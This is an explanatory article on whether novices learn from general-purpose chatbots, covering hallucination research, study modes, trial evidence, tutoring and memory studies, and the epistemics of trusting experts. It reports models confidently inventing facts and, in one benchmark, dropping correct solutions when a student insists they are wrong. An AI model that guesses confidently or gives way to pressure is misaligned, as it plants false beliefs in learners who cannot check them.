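# Learning an Unfamiliar Subject from a General-Purpose Chatbot

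## What it means to learn from a chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best known in 2026 are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Hundreds of millions of people use them to ask questions on almost any subject, often one they know little about, such as how a vaccine works, what a bond yield is, or why the Roman republic fell. Unlike a textbook, which is the same for every reader, a chatbot writes a new explanation for each question, at whatever level the person asks for. An editor has usually reviewed a textbook, but nobody reviews a chatbot's explanation before the learner reads it.

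Researchers disagree about whether people who study a subject with a chatbot come away knowing it. Some of the disagreement is real, and some arises because researchers use the word "learning" for different measurements.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to predict the next word throughout an enormous body of text. In post-training, they adjust it further, with examples and ratings, so that it answers questions helpfully. Many chatbots now also search the web or write out intermediate reasoning first, but they still compose the reply word by word.

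This process is far better at producing fluent sentences than true ones, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why. (A "hallucination" is a plausible falsehood from a language model.) Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur in millions of sentences, so a model reproduces them almost perfectly. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so if the training text never mentions it, the model can't infer it from the rest of the text. The model can still produce a sentence with the wrong date as easily as one with the right date.

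Kalai and colleagues made the argument exact with a sorting test. The test sorts a set of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods of the same kind, by the probability the model gives each one. They proved that a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its rate of sorting mistakes, as long as wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities fit the training text well overall. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one. If the model has no information about a person's birthday, the sorting is wrong about half the time, and doubling that rate means nearly every such birthday it gives will be false. A related result concerns facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays do, the pretrained model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

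A model could avoid all this by replying "I don't know", and post-training could in principle teach it to. But most of the tests developers use to judge models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while a blank scores zero. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that the human raters whose judgements steer post-training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, which further encourages guessing.

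The result can look convincing. In May 2025 Kalai's team asked three chatbots, none of them searching the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, gave a title and the year 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title and dated it to 2005 at Harvard, and Llama gave a third and dated it to 2007 at MIT. All three titles and years were wrong, but nothing in the wording suggested this.

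Models have improved since, and hallucinations have become less common, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes. But *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that, for models working without outside tools, most of the gain on factual questions came from knowing more facts, and less from recognizing what they don't know. A November 2026 measurement in *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, fits that argument. The developers counted how often each model declined to answer the factual questions it didn't get right. Two of the three leading commercial-grade "frontier" models almost always guessed. The Jais models mostly declined, so developers can train models to guess less.

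A chatbot is probably most reliable on standard introductory material, which thousands of texts repeat, and least reliable on particulars such as dates, references and quotations. A beginner can't easily tell where it becomes less reliable. An *undetected error* is a false statement by the chatbot that the learner accepts. Measuring how often these errors occur requires experiments.

### Ordinary chatbots, tutoring chatbots and study modes

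A *general-purpose chatbot* is a conversational language model that a company offers for any task and that people use without customizing it. A *tutoring chatbot* is one instructed or built to teach, for example by giving hints and questions before answers. If you ask why bond prices fall when interest rates rise, a general-purpose chatbot will explain, while a tutoring chatbot may instead ask what you would pay for an old bond yielding 3% when new ones yield 5%. Both can use the same underlying model.

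Since 2025, the large companies have offered tutoring as a setting in their general-purpose products. *Introducing study mode* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a switch in ChatGPT that adds guiding questions, hints and quizzes, and that users can turn on and off mid-conversation. OpenAI built it from system instructions, which are standing directions the company places ahead of the user's messages. Anthropic had offered universities a similar learning mode since April of that year and soon opened it to everyone, as Engadget reported in *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. Google also changed the model itself. *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025) reports that better prompting alone had not produced a good learning tool, so Google trained a family of models for teaching, called LearnLM, and merged its abilities into Gemini.

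A study mode changes how a chatbot converses more than how reliable its content is. ChatGPT's study mode runs on the same models as ordinary chats, and OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* warns that it can make mistakes and sometimes gives a direct answer anyway. *TeachLM* (2025) reports dozens of hand-run conversations with the study modes of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the modes gave away answers, talked too much and often missed what the learner already knew. The test was informal, and those models are now old. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes reminders that steer under-18s towards study mode when they seem to be dodging homework, and hours during which it is on by default. Most adults still get the general-purpose chatbot unless they choose otherwise.

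A chatbot made for teaching will not necessarily teach, and how people use it can matter more than how its makers describe it. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues gave some University of Maryland classes a course assistant built on GPT-4o, which instructors could set to tutor or to answer directly. Students in those classes finished with lower grades than students in classes without it. About 74% of requests to the assistant sought information, explanations or solutions, and only 11% involved practice or test preparation.

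### Who counts as a novice

A *novice* is a person with little *prior knowledge* of a subject, meaning what they knew about it before the session. The term doesn't describe general ability. A history professor asking a first question about gene editing is a novice, and so is a thirteen-year-old who struggles with every subject at school. The two will probably use the same explanation differently, because the professor has long practice in checking sources, spotting steps that don't follow and noticing when they have only half understood something.

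Studies often blur knowledge of a subject with skill at learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, separated the two fairly well by giving undergraduates, who are practised learners, topics chosen because most students knew little about them. The topics were blockchain, carbon capture and the gene-editing method CRISPR, and a short quiz beforehand checked what each student knew. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a trial by Google and the organisation Fab AI with 1,763 school pupils in Sierra Leone, found that those who began with stronger mathematics gained more from Gemini's Guided Learning. But a pupil with a high mathematics score probably knows more mathematics and also reads and studies better, so we can't tell which of these helped. In a study of study mode, described in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes*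 (2026), OpenAI asked separately about earlier coursework and about study habits, which at least makes it possible to distinguish the two.

### Scores with help and scores without it

Suppose a student called Ana works through twenty exercises with a chatbot open and gets 17 right. She would have got 11 right alone. The next day she takes a closed-book test of twenty similar questions and gets 10 right. If she had practised alone, she would have got 12.

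Her exercise score of 17 is *assisted performance*, how well a person does while the chatbot is available. Her test score of 10 is *unaided performance*, how well she does afterwards without it, which is the usual measure of learning. Another test days or weeks later would measure *retention*. The chatbot raised Ana's exercise score by six marks and lowered her test score by two. Its effect on her learning is the drop from 12 to 10, not from 17 to 10, since anyone's score may fall when help goes away.

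Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, make the same distinction between performance, which may depend on temporary support, and learning, which a person keeps and can apply alone to new problems. They give the example of a student who crams the night before a test, who can do well in the morning but remember little of it later.

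Something like Ana's case has happened on a large scale. Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), these students scored 48% higher in practice than students who had no access, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without the chatbot. Another group used a tutoring version that gave hints. That group also did better in practice, but according to Barnard, Fesler and Loeb in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, it scored no differently on the exam from students without a chatbot. The usual explanation is *outsourcing*, which means having the chatbot do the work that was meant to produce the learning.

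### How to read a trial

If Ana practises with a chatbot, nobody can observe how she would have done practising alone. Researchers get round this with a *randomised trial*, in which chance decides who gets the chatbot and who goes into the control group without it. The groups then differ on average only in whether they have the chatbot, so a large enough gap in their later scores can be attributed to it. If students chose for themselves, the keener or more desperate ones might pick the chatbot, and the scores would reflect that too.

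Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment this way with 211 undergraduates. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to study the topic and write an essay. The control group could use anything except AI, while the AI group could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4o, an older model than those people use in late 2026. On a test taken straight afterwards without any aids, the control group averaged 56.3% and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher.

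Whether 7.2 points is a lot depends on how much scores vary anyway. The *standard deviation* (SD) measures the usual spread of scores in a group. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. The SD in the control group was about 26 points, so the effect was 7.2 divided by 26, or 0.28 SD. On a bell curve, an effect of that size would lift a student from the middle of the control group to about the 61st percentile. The test had five questions, so 7.2 points is roughly a third of one question per student.

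How much an advantage appears to shrink can depend on the unit. A week later the AI group was still ahead by 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD. Its advantage had nearly halved in points but had shrunk by only a quarter in SDs, because scores on the second test were less spread out. Percentages can mislead too. The first gain of 7.2 points is also a 13% improvement, since 7.2 is 13% of 56.3. The 48% and 17% in the mathematics trial are relative figures of the same kind.

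The margin of error in a published result matters too. The Sierra Leone trial found a gain of 0.258 SD, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be anywhere from close to nothing to nearly half an SD. It also matters whether a study measures the effect of being offered a chatbot or of using one. About 70% of Contractor and Reyes's AI group used it, and the reported figures average over everyone who was offered it.

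### Effective compared with what, for whom and when

"Do chatbots help people learn?" is too vague to have a single answer. A more useful question is whether a person with a given amount of prior knowledge and skill at studying would know more, unaided and after a stated delay, if they used a chatbot than if they used a named alternative. The alternatives vary a great deal between trials.

| Trial | Chatbot | Compared with | Measured |
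|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | ChatGPT (GPT-4o), as it comes | Reading and web search without AI | Right after, and one week later |
| OpenAI, 2025 trial | ChatGPT's study mode | Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries off | Exams after timed study sessions |
| *Teaching with Gemini* | Guided Learning (Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro), led by teachers | Ordinary mathematics lessons | End of a trial of about nine weeks |
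| Liu and colleagues | Course assistant built on GPT-4o | The same or similar courses without it | Final course grades |

Almost any explanation teaches more than none, so a chatbot that does better than no instruction may still teach less than a decent textbook. Other experiments have compared chatbots with note-taking, human tutors and well-run university classes. Matching a good teacher would be a far stronger result than outperforming no instruction. Web search has become an awkward comparison because search engines now put AI-written answers at the top of the page, and OpenAI had to switch these off for its control group. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher than that group in microeconomics, but their neuroscience scores were indistinguishable from the control group's.

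The comparison should also account for study time. If a chatbot lets students finish sooner and they stop there, they may learn less in total even though they learn more per minute. For this reason, Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same time limit, and both groups spent equally long on average. Their result is therefore about learning per minute of study, and it can't show how long students would study if they chose for themselves.

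The evidence is weakest on how well students do when they are tested after a delay. Barnard and colleagues cite a review that found more than 800 relevant papers on AI in schools, of which only 20 could support firm conclusions about cause and effect. Most of the 20 measured short-term performance on tasks, and few followed students long enough to see what they remembered.

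## The theoretical case for and against

Before anyone had tested a chatbot on learners, there were good reasons to expect both benefits and harm. Most come from older research on human tutors, memory, and how laypeople decide whom to trust.

### The comparison with a human tutor

The case for chatbots starts from the fact that pupils who work with a tutor usually learn more than those who only attend class. A tutor explains things when the pupil gets stuck, at the level the pupil needs, and answers follow-up questions. A chatbot can do this at any hour for little or no money, and pupils need not feel foolish for asking it the same question repeatedly. It should therefore provide at least some of the benefit of tutoring.

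For decades, enthusiasts put that gain at two standard deviations, enough to lift a pupil from the middle of a class to the 98th percentile. The figure comes from *The 2 Sigma Problem* (Bloom, 1984), an essay by an educational psychologist who relied mainly on the dissertations of two of his students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* went back to those dissertations. Anania and Burke had taught schoolchildren probability or map-making for three weeks, and the tutored pupils did finish about two standard deviations ahead of pupils in an ordinary class.

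But the tutored pupils also got extra testing and teaching. Those who scored below 80% or 90% on a unit quiz got corrections and then a second quiz, which the ordinary class never took. They also got about an hour more teaching a week, from tutors with special training. A third group had the quizzes and corrections but no tutor, and it scored about 1.1 SD above the ordinary class, which leaves roughly 0.9 SD for the tutoring itself. Even that figure is inflated, because the final tests covered only the three weeks' material. In a 1982 review of tutoring studies, the average effect was 0.84 SD on narrow tests the researchers had written and 0.27 SD on broad standardized ones.

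Reviews of many trials find much smaller effects than Bloom did. *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2024) pooled 89 randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.288 SD, down from 0.37 SD in an earlier version. An effect of 0.288 SD is still large for education. Education Next's *To Address Pandemic Learning Loss, Evidence Points to Tutoring* equates it to about four extra months of learning for a typical elementary pupil, and reports effects of 0.13 to 0.20 SD for smaller classes and 0.08 to 0.09 SD for summer school.

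Tutoring also becomes less effective as programmes grow. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale*, found an average effect of 0.42 SD across 265 trials. Among programmes like those an American school district might run, measured by standardized tests, the average was 0.21 SD for those with 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 SD for those with 1,000 or more. They found evidence that the quality of delivery often slips with size, and they suspect that pupils who join later have less to gain. Good tutors are also scarce. Of the American schools that offered intensive tutoring in late 2022, only 20% strongly agreed that they could provide it effectively to every pupil who needed it. A chatbot looks most attractive here because it can serve more learners without running short of tutors or lowering the quality of service.

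The weak step in the argument is the assumption that explanations make tutoring work. Nickow and colleagues found the largest effects in programmes that used teachers or classroom assistants, met at least three days a week, took place during school hours and served younger children. Those features regularly bring a child together with an adult who can see whether the child is working, and have little to do with how well the adult explains the material. A handbook chapter from AEFP, an association for research on education policy, likewise describes high-impact tutoring as intensive and built on a relationship. A general-purpose chatbot supplies explanations but leaves learners to show up regularly, quiz themselves and notice whether they are working.

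The tutoring figures are a poor predictor of chatbots' effects. The 0.28 SD that Contractor and Reyes found for ChatGPT is close to Nickow's 0.288 SD for tutoring, but this doesn't show that the chatbot matched a human tutor. Contractor and Reyes used a five-question test on one topic, and a test that narrow tends to produce bigger effects than the standardized exams in many tutoring trials.

### Effort, memory and the beginner

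Research on memory gives the strongest reasons for worry. *Retrieval practice* means recalling something instead of looking at it again, and psychologists regard it as one of the most dependable ways to make knowledge last. In a 2006 experiment, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they could remember. Five minutes later the rereaders recalled more, 81% against 75%. A week later they recalled 42%, while the students who had tested themselves recalled 56%. The extra quizzes in Anania's experiment probably helped partly through retrieval practice. Education Next reports that her tutored pupils scored 11 percentage points higher on the second quiz than on the first in week one, and 30 points higher in week three.

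The psychologist Robert Bjork used the term *desirable difficulties* for conditions that slow a learner down during study but improve retention. They include retrieving information from memory, spacing study over several days, mixing different types of problem, and attempting an answer before seeing it. The argument against chatbots is that lasting knowledge depends on this kind of effort, which a general-purpose chatbot removes by default because it gives a complete answer within seconds. If so, people who study with a chatbot should do well while using it but remember less later.

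The argument that chatbots hinder learning by removing useful difficulty needs two qualifications. First, a difficulty helps only if the learner can overcome it, and much effort teaches nothing. If a chatbot saves a learner twenty minutes of opening irrelevant web pages, it may not reduce what they learn. Second, a chatbot doesn't have to remove the useful effort. It will set a quiz on request, although the learner has to think of asking.

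A different line of research suggests that beginners should struggle less. According to *cognitive load theory*, which John Sweller began developing in the 1980s, a person can hold only a few new items in mind at once. A beginner working out what a one-year bond paying 3% is worth when new bonds pay 5% has to keep track of the payment, the interest rate and the original price while looking for a method. That leaves little attention for the idea that connects them. A *worked example* gives the beginner the method. The old bond will pay $103 in a year for every $100 originally lent. To have $103 in a year at 5%, you would need to invest 103 divided by 1.05 today, or about $98.10. Nobody will pay more than that for the old bond, so its price has fallen. Sweller and others found that beginners generally learn more from studying worked examples than from spending the same time trying to solve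 problems.

The advantage disappears as people learn, and can become a disadvantage. Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and colleagues called this the *expertise reversal effect*. In their experiments with trade apprentices, beginners understood electrical wiring diagrams best with explanatory text built in. After more training, they did best with the diagram alone. Someone who already knows how a circuit works doesn't need the text, but still spends attention reading it and matching it to what they know.

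Learning science does not always favour struggle, though critics of chatbots often cite it as if it did. The expertise reversal effect is the finding that detailed guidance helps beginners but becomes less useful, and can even get in the way, as they learn more. Someone who has never heard of a bond yield should therefore learn better from a clear, worked explanation, which a general-purpose chatbot produces on request. A tutoring chatbot that meets every question with another question could be the worse choice for a true beginner. After an hour or a week, however, the learner is no longer quite a beginner, and each further explanation starts to crowd out practice. A good teacher would notice this and stop explaining, but a general-purpose chatbot will continue for as long as the learner keeps asking.

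The worked-example findings also come from experiments in which the examples were correct and the learners studied them. These conditions may not hold for chatbot users. A student who just copies $98.10 into a homework answer hasn't studied the working above it, however good it is.

### Why a clear explanation can feel like knowledge

People can't directly inspect how much they know, so they judge it partly by how easy the material is to take in. Ease is a reasonable clue when it comes from the learner's own mastery, but it can also come from the way someone else has presented the material. Psychologists call mistaking that kind of ease for mastery a *fluency illusion*.

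In a 2013 study, Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students one of two short videos explaining why calico cats are nearly always female. The content was the same, but in one video the speaker talked smoothly to the camera, and in the other the speaker hunched over notes and read haltingly. Students who watched the smooth version expected to remember more, but when tested they remembered about as much as the others.

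Chatbots almost always produce smooth text, for the reasons Kalai and colleagues gave. A good textbook or lecturer can cause the same illusion, but a textbook usually has some hard passages, where readers can see that their understanding stops. With a chatbot, learners can keep asking for simpler versions until nothing feels hard. They can then follow the explanation, may well assume that they could also give it, and so stop studying too early. This can happen even if the chatbot makes no mistakes. Learners can test themselves by closing the window and explaining the subject from memory. Researchers have begun to use surveys and usage records to measure how often people misjudge their understanding in practice.

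### Checking an answer you couldn't have given

The next worry applies when the explanation is wrong, and it goes back to Plato's *Meno*. Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something they don't know, or recognize it if they stumble on it. A chatbot sometimes states falsehoods in the same tone as truths, and you need to know the subject to pick them out by their content. Novices don't, so on this argument we should expect them to accept some of the falsehoods. *Why a careless use of AI tools* (2025) concludes that people who use AI to gain knowledge must know how to verify what it tells them.

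Socrates' answer to Meno shows where the argument is too strong. He asks an uneducated enslaved boy to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. The boy doubles the side, counts, and sees that the new square is four times as big. After more questions, he finds that the square drawn on the diagonal is the right size. Socrates concludes that the boy was remembering something his soul already knew. A plainer reading is that he could recognize the answer because he could count. In mathematics, and in programming where you can run the code, checking an answer often takes much less knowledge than producing it.

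Researchers have since put the same puzzle to ChatGPT. According to the University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to think on the fly*, they point out that students can't trust its proofs as they might those in a reputable textbook. They suggest using this to teach, since testing a doubtful proof builds the skill of judging proofs. That is sensible for geometry, where a student can count squares as the boy did, but most subjects offer no such check. A beginner who reads a confident paragraph on why the Roman republic fell can't test it that way. Scholars at the University of Adelaide also doubt that language models provoke thought in the way deep, philosophical learning requires, and they urge caution in schools (Pacillo, 2024, *LLMs are unsuited for meeting the standards of Platonic epistemology in education*).

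### Goldman's checks, applied to a chatbot

People often rightly trust doctors and mechanics whose work they can't check. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks when such trust is justified. He imagines a novice who hears two experts disagree and has to decide which one to believe without becoming an expert. Much of what the experts say is *esoteric*, meaning that the novice can't tell whether it is true, but the novice can check their *exoteric* statements. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track record. A chatbot usually gives one view, so a learner has to look for disagreement, but the same evidence is relevant to whether a single source deserves trust.

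Most of the premises in an argument between experts are esoteric, so a novice can seldom judge them directly. But if one expert answers every objection and the other keeps failing to, Goldman thinks the novice may reasonably infer that the first knows more. He adds quickness and smoothness as weaker signs, and warns that well-coached witnesses have both. These signs are close to worthless with a chatbot, because it replies to any objection at once and in good prose, whether or not it has a good reply. Magnus (2025) explains in *On trusting chatbots* that style is a fair clue to knowledge among humans, because someone who can write like a physicist has usually learned some physics along the way, whereas a chatbot can have the style without the knowledge.

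Some chatbot mistakes are obvious enough to warn a novice that the chatbot is unreliable. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, and it named the thesis's proponents as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a novice can tell from the thesis's name that Popper and Lewis are wrong. Magnus was using ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, however, and newer models make fewer mistakes this obvious. That is mostly an improvement, but it leaves novices with fewer warnings of subtler errors.

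Agreement among experts seems a better guide, and Goldman uses simple probability to show when it is. Suppose a source endorses a claim 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false. Its endorsement triples the odds that the claim is true, so a novice who began at even odds should be 75% confident. If a second, equally reliable source judges the claim independently and endorses it, the odds triple again and confidence rises to 90%. But if the second source simply repeats the first, it would have agreed either way, and confidence should stay at 75%. A second endorsement should raise confidence only if the second source is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. Goldman's examples of uninformative agreement are a guru with devoted followers and a rumour repeated by four people who heard it from each other. Coady, in *When experts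 disagree*, argues that the principle behind this argument isn't true in general and that the examples are unconvincing.

Chatbots look rather like the guru's followers, since their developers train them on much of the same text. Magnus concludes that asking several of them is little better than asking one, but that seems too pessimistic for some questions. When Kalai's team asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation, they gave three different titles, so anyone who asked all three would have known that at least two were wrong. Guesses about arbitrary facts tend to differ, so agreement on such a fact is evidence that it is correct. A popular myth, however, appears throughout the training text, and the chatbots may well all repeat it. Comparing chatbots should therefore catch invented dates and references better than it catches common misconceptions. A source outside the chatbots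 is safer in both cases, though Magnus asks why someone willing to consult one would need the chatbot at all. A learner may want the chatbot for the explanation and a reference work to check two or three facts in it.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since a degree means that established experts were satisfied with what the holder knew. Exam results and specialist reviews are similar evidence for chatbots. But a degree is informative because a person who knows one part of a subject usually knows the related parts, and a chemist who passed her finals is unlikely to be confused about the elements. Magnus argues that a chatbot's reliability on one topic is little indication of its reliability on the next, and that companies keep changing the model behind the name. A high score is still useful as an average rate of correct answers, but the learner can't use it to identify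 the wrong ones.

As an example of how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A chatbot isn't paid to favour a particular account of the Roman republic, but its makers have an interest in pleasing users, and their training methods tend to reward confident guesses. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to notice, because they have no unbiased rival for comparison. Overconfidence is a shared bias of this kind among chatbots, so it doesn't help a novice choose between them, though a novice who knows about it can discount a confident tone from any of them.

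Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of expertise. In his example, a layperson today can only take an astronomer's word that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, and so must a mechanic whose repairs work. This check also works well for chatbots when the answer leads to a visible result, such as a working spreadsheet or a tap that stops dripping, but it works poorly for explanations, because no later event shows the learner whether an account of the Roman republic was right.

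Testing a chatbot on what a learner already knows is also a poor way to decide whether to trust it on the rest. The test is sound for an ordinary source, since it would be a coincidence if the source's knowledge ran out exactly where the learner's did. With a chatbot it may not be a coincidence, because the parts of a subject that a learner has picked up are probably the parts most people write about, and a chatbot gets those right most often. ChatGPT gave Magnus a good account of inductive risk, a widely discussed topic, and then a poor one of an obscure thesis closely related to it.

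The learner is left with a patchy set of checks. They can look for internal contradictions and for disagreement between sources on specific facts, consult average scores, give less weight to confidence in general, and check the results they can see. Goldman ends by calling the novice's situation "often daunting" even with human experts, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up the problem as he framed it.

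Some philosophers conclude that a chatbot can't pass on knowledge. Pritchard, in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that generative AI is an unsafe source of information, so trusting it can't give us knowledge. "Unsafe" here roughly means that the belief could easily have been false, even if it happens to be true. How easily depends on the question and the model. Few readers check a textbook, and they do well because its errors are rare. If a chatbot's errors on introductory material were as rare, a beginner who couldn't detect them would lose little. The argument from Meno explains why novices miss errors, but not how many errors chatbots make.

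### Willingham's rule

In *Students should only use AI for things*, the psychologist Daniel Willingham (2026) argues that students working on their own should use AI only for what they already know how to do well. Teachers assign a ninth-grader an essay, he reasons, because the mental work of writing it produces learning. If AI does that work, the student doesn't learn. He makes an exception for tasks students have mastered because doing those themselves would teach them little.

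He draws an analogy to the calculator. An engineering student loses nothing by using one for the long multiplication in a problem set, but a student still learning algebra shouldn't use its algebra functions. He added the word "well" to account for students who are merely competent, since a ninth-grader who can write a decent paragraph still needs to write many more. He also thinks the common school policy of allowing AI to assist as long as the student stays in charge suits a workplace, where the product matters, better than a classroom.

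Willingham considers the objection that AI could support learning by criticising a student's attempts. He replies that novices don't know enough to ask good questions, so the AI will fill in the details of a vague request and push them towards a polished product, which they will accept. Students could ask for criticism and counterarguments instead, but he thinks it is asking a lot of human nature to expect them to choose the harder path regularly. He exempts products made specifically for teaching. The rule therefore applies to general-purpose chatbots, but it's unclear whether it covers a study mode that a student can switch off.

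An obvious objection is that the rule excludes explanation along with outsourcing. Someone who asks why bond prices fall when interest rates rise hasn't handed over any work. They could ask a teacher or consult a textbook in the same way, and nobody tells students to read textbooks only on subjects they have mastered. Taken literally, the rule also limits the chatbot's help to students who already know the subject, for whom explanations are least useful under the expertise reversal effect, and withholds it from the beginners who need it. Willingham's premises support a narrower rule, that students shouldn't let AI do the mental work an assignment exists to make them do.

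A fair reply is that understanding something unaided can also be mental work. A student who reads two accounts of the bond market, sees that they don't quite match and works out why has done work that a chatbot's summary would have done for them. Willingham lists combining several sources among the benefits of writing a paper. The disagreement is therefore about whether the effort a chatbot removes is the kind that teaches, and the answer probably depends on whether the learner already has a rough picture of the subject. His point about motivation also fits a student with a deadline better than an adult who asks about vaccines out of curiosity, and who may otherwise do only a quick web search or not look into the subject at all.

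### What the evidence can test

Each of these arguments implies something that researchers could observe, and some of them imply opposite things.

- If the tutoring comparison is sound, people who use a chatbot for explanations should score higher unaided than people who spend the same time with ordinary reading or web search. A gain that appears only on a short quiz straight afterwards would be weak support.
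- If retrieval and desirable difficulties matter as much as psychologists think, a chatbot that supplies answers during practice should raise assisted performance and lower retention. The harm should be smaller when the chatbot gives hints.
- If fluent text creates an illusion of knowledge, chatbot users should overestimate their later test scores by more than people who studied the same content in a rougher form.
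- If Meno's problem is the main one, people should miss more of a chatbot's errors the less they know about the subject, and a general warning that chatbots make mistakes should help them less than a second source does.
- If Willingham is right about human nature, records of what students actually type should contain many requests for finished work and few for criticism or quizzes.

The sharpest conflict is over prior knowledge. Cognitive load theory implies that the people who know least should gain most from a chatbot's explanations, but the argument from Meno implies that they are the most exposed to its errors. Both can be true, in which case the result of any trial will depend on how often the chatbot was wrong about the topic studied. Novices could gain most in a trial on a well-known topic, yet come away with the most false beliefs in a trial on an obscure one.

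## Experiments on whether learners notice errors

The number of false beliefs a beginner picks up from a chatbot depends on how often it answers beginners' questions wrongly and how often the beginner notices. Researchers usually measure these separately, either by asking a model questions with known answers and counting its mistakes, or by showing learners wrong answers and counting how many they fail to notice.

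### How often current chatbots are wrong

No single error rate covers everything a learner might ask. The closest estimate for everyday use comes from OpenAI's test of GPT-5.2 Thinking, a late-2025 model, on thousands of prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. According to Aigazine, an AI news site, about 0.8% of the model's claims were false, and 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. The rate per answer is higher because an answer makes many claims. If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being false, an eight-claim answer has about a 6% chance of containing a falsehood.

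OpenAI's newer models make fewer errors, but its comparisons give the size of the improvement rather than the error rate. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model in 2026, made 52.5% fewer false claims than the previous default on questions about medicine, law and finance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged for mistakes. Such conversations are unusually error-prone, so they can't show how often either model errs in ordinary use. The best models probably now make errors in fewer than 5.8% of everyday answers.

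Tests on course material give a better idea of where the remaining errors are. *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (2026) tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot and Claude on exam questions, asking each question several times. All five earned full marks every time on objects and classes, the basics of such a course, and four of the five did so on strings, files and lists. On interfaces, a more abstract topic, ChatGPT averaged 1.87 marks out of 2 and DeepSeek 1.55. One recurring mistake was sorting in the wrong order. A program with that mistake runs without an error message, so to notice it a beginner would have to check the output and know what order to expect.

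Statics, the study of forces in structures that don't move, is a standard early course for engineers. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 200 problems about trusses, the triangulated frames found in bridges and roofs. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.0% of them, and five other models solved more than 90%. GPT-5.6 Luna, also from OpenAI, had the lowest score, at 64.5%. Students can therefore infer little about a model's reliability from the company that made it. Progress has still been fast. In an earlier evaluation cited in the paper, GPT-4 correctly answered only 14% of a set of statics exam questions.

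Apostolakis and colleagues also looked for a kind of error that accuracy scores miss. They gave each model a correct solution and a message from an imaginary student, who insisted that it was wrong and that friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed. The models often agreed with the student. Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution in only 1.6% of the problems it had solved, but GLM-5.3-Flash, a model whose files anyone can download, did so in 50.0% of those it had solved. The team didn't ask the models a neutral question about the same correct solutions, so some of these rejections may reflect a general tendency to find fault. Either way, a learner who doubts a correct answer can come away with a wrong one.

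*Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) counted faulty answers to questions about stroke care. In October 2025, GPT-5 gave two answers with invented information and one with a critical mistake, while OpenAI's older o3 gave nine with invented information. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5 gave no answers with either fault, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro still made one critical mistake. These are counts rather than rates, but they clearly fell between 2025 and 2026.

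Chatbots can still fail at tasks that most people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The team wrote the prompts in sets of four slight variations on the same task. They also calculated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each prompt in a set four times, and the same five models averaged 85.8%. A model that has just answered correctly can therefore fail on a nearly identical question. Visual perception tasks accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The team kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so errors on easy questions in general should be rarer.

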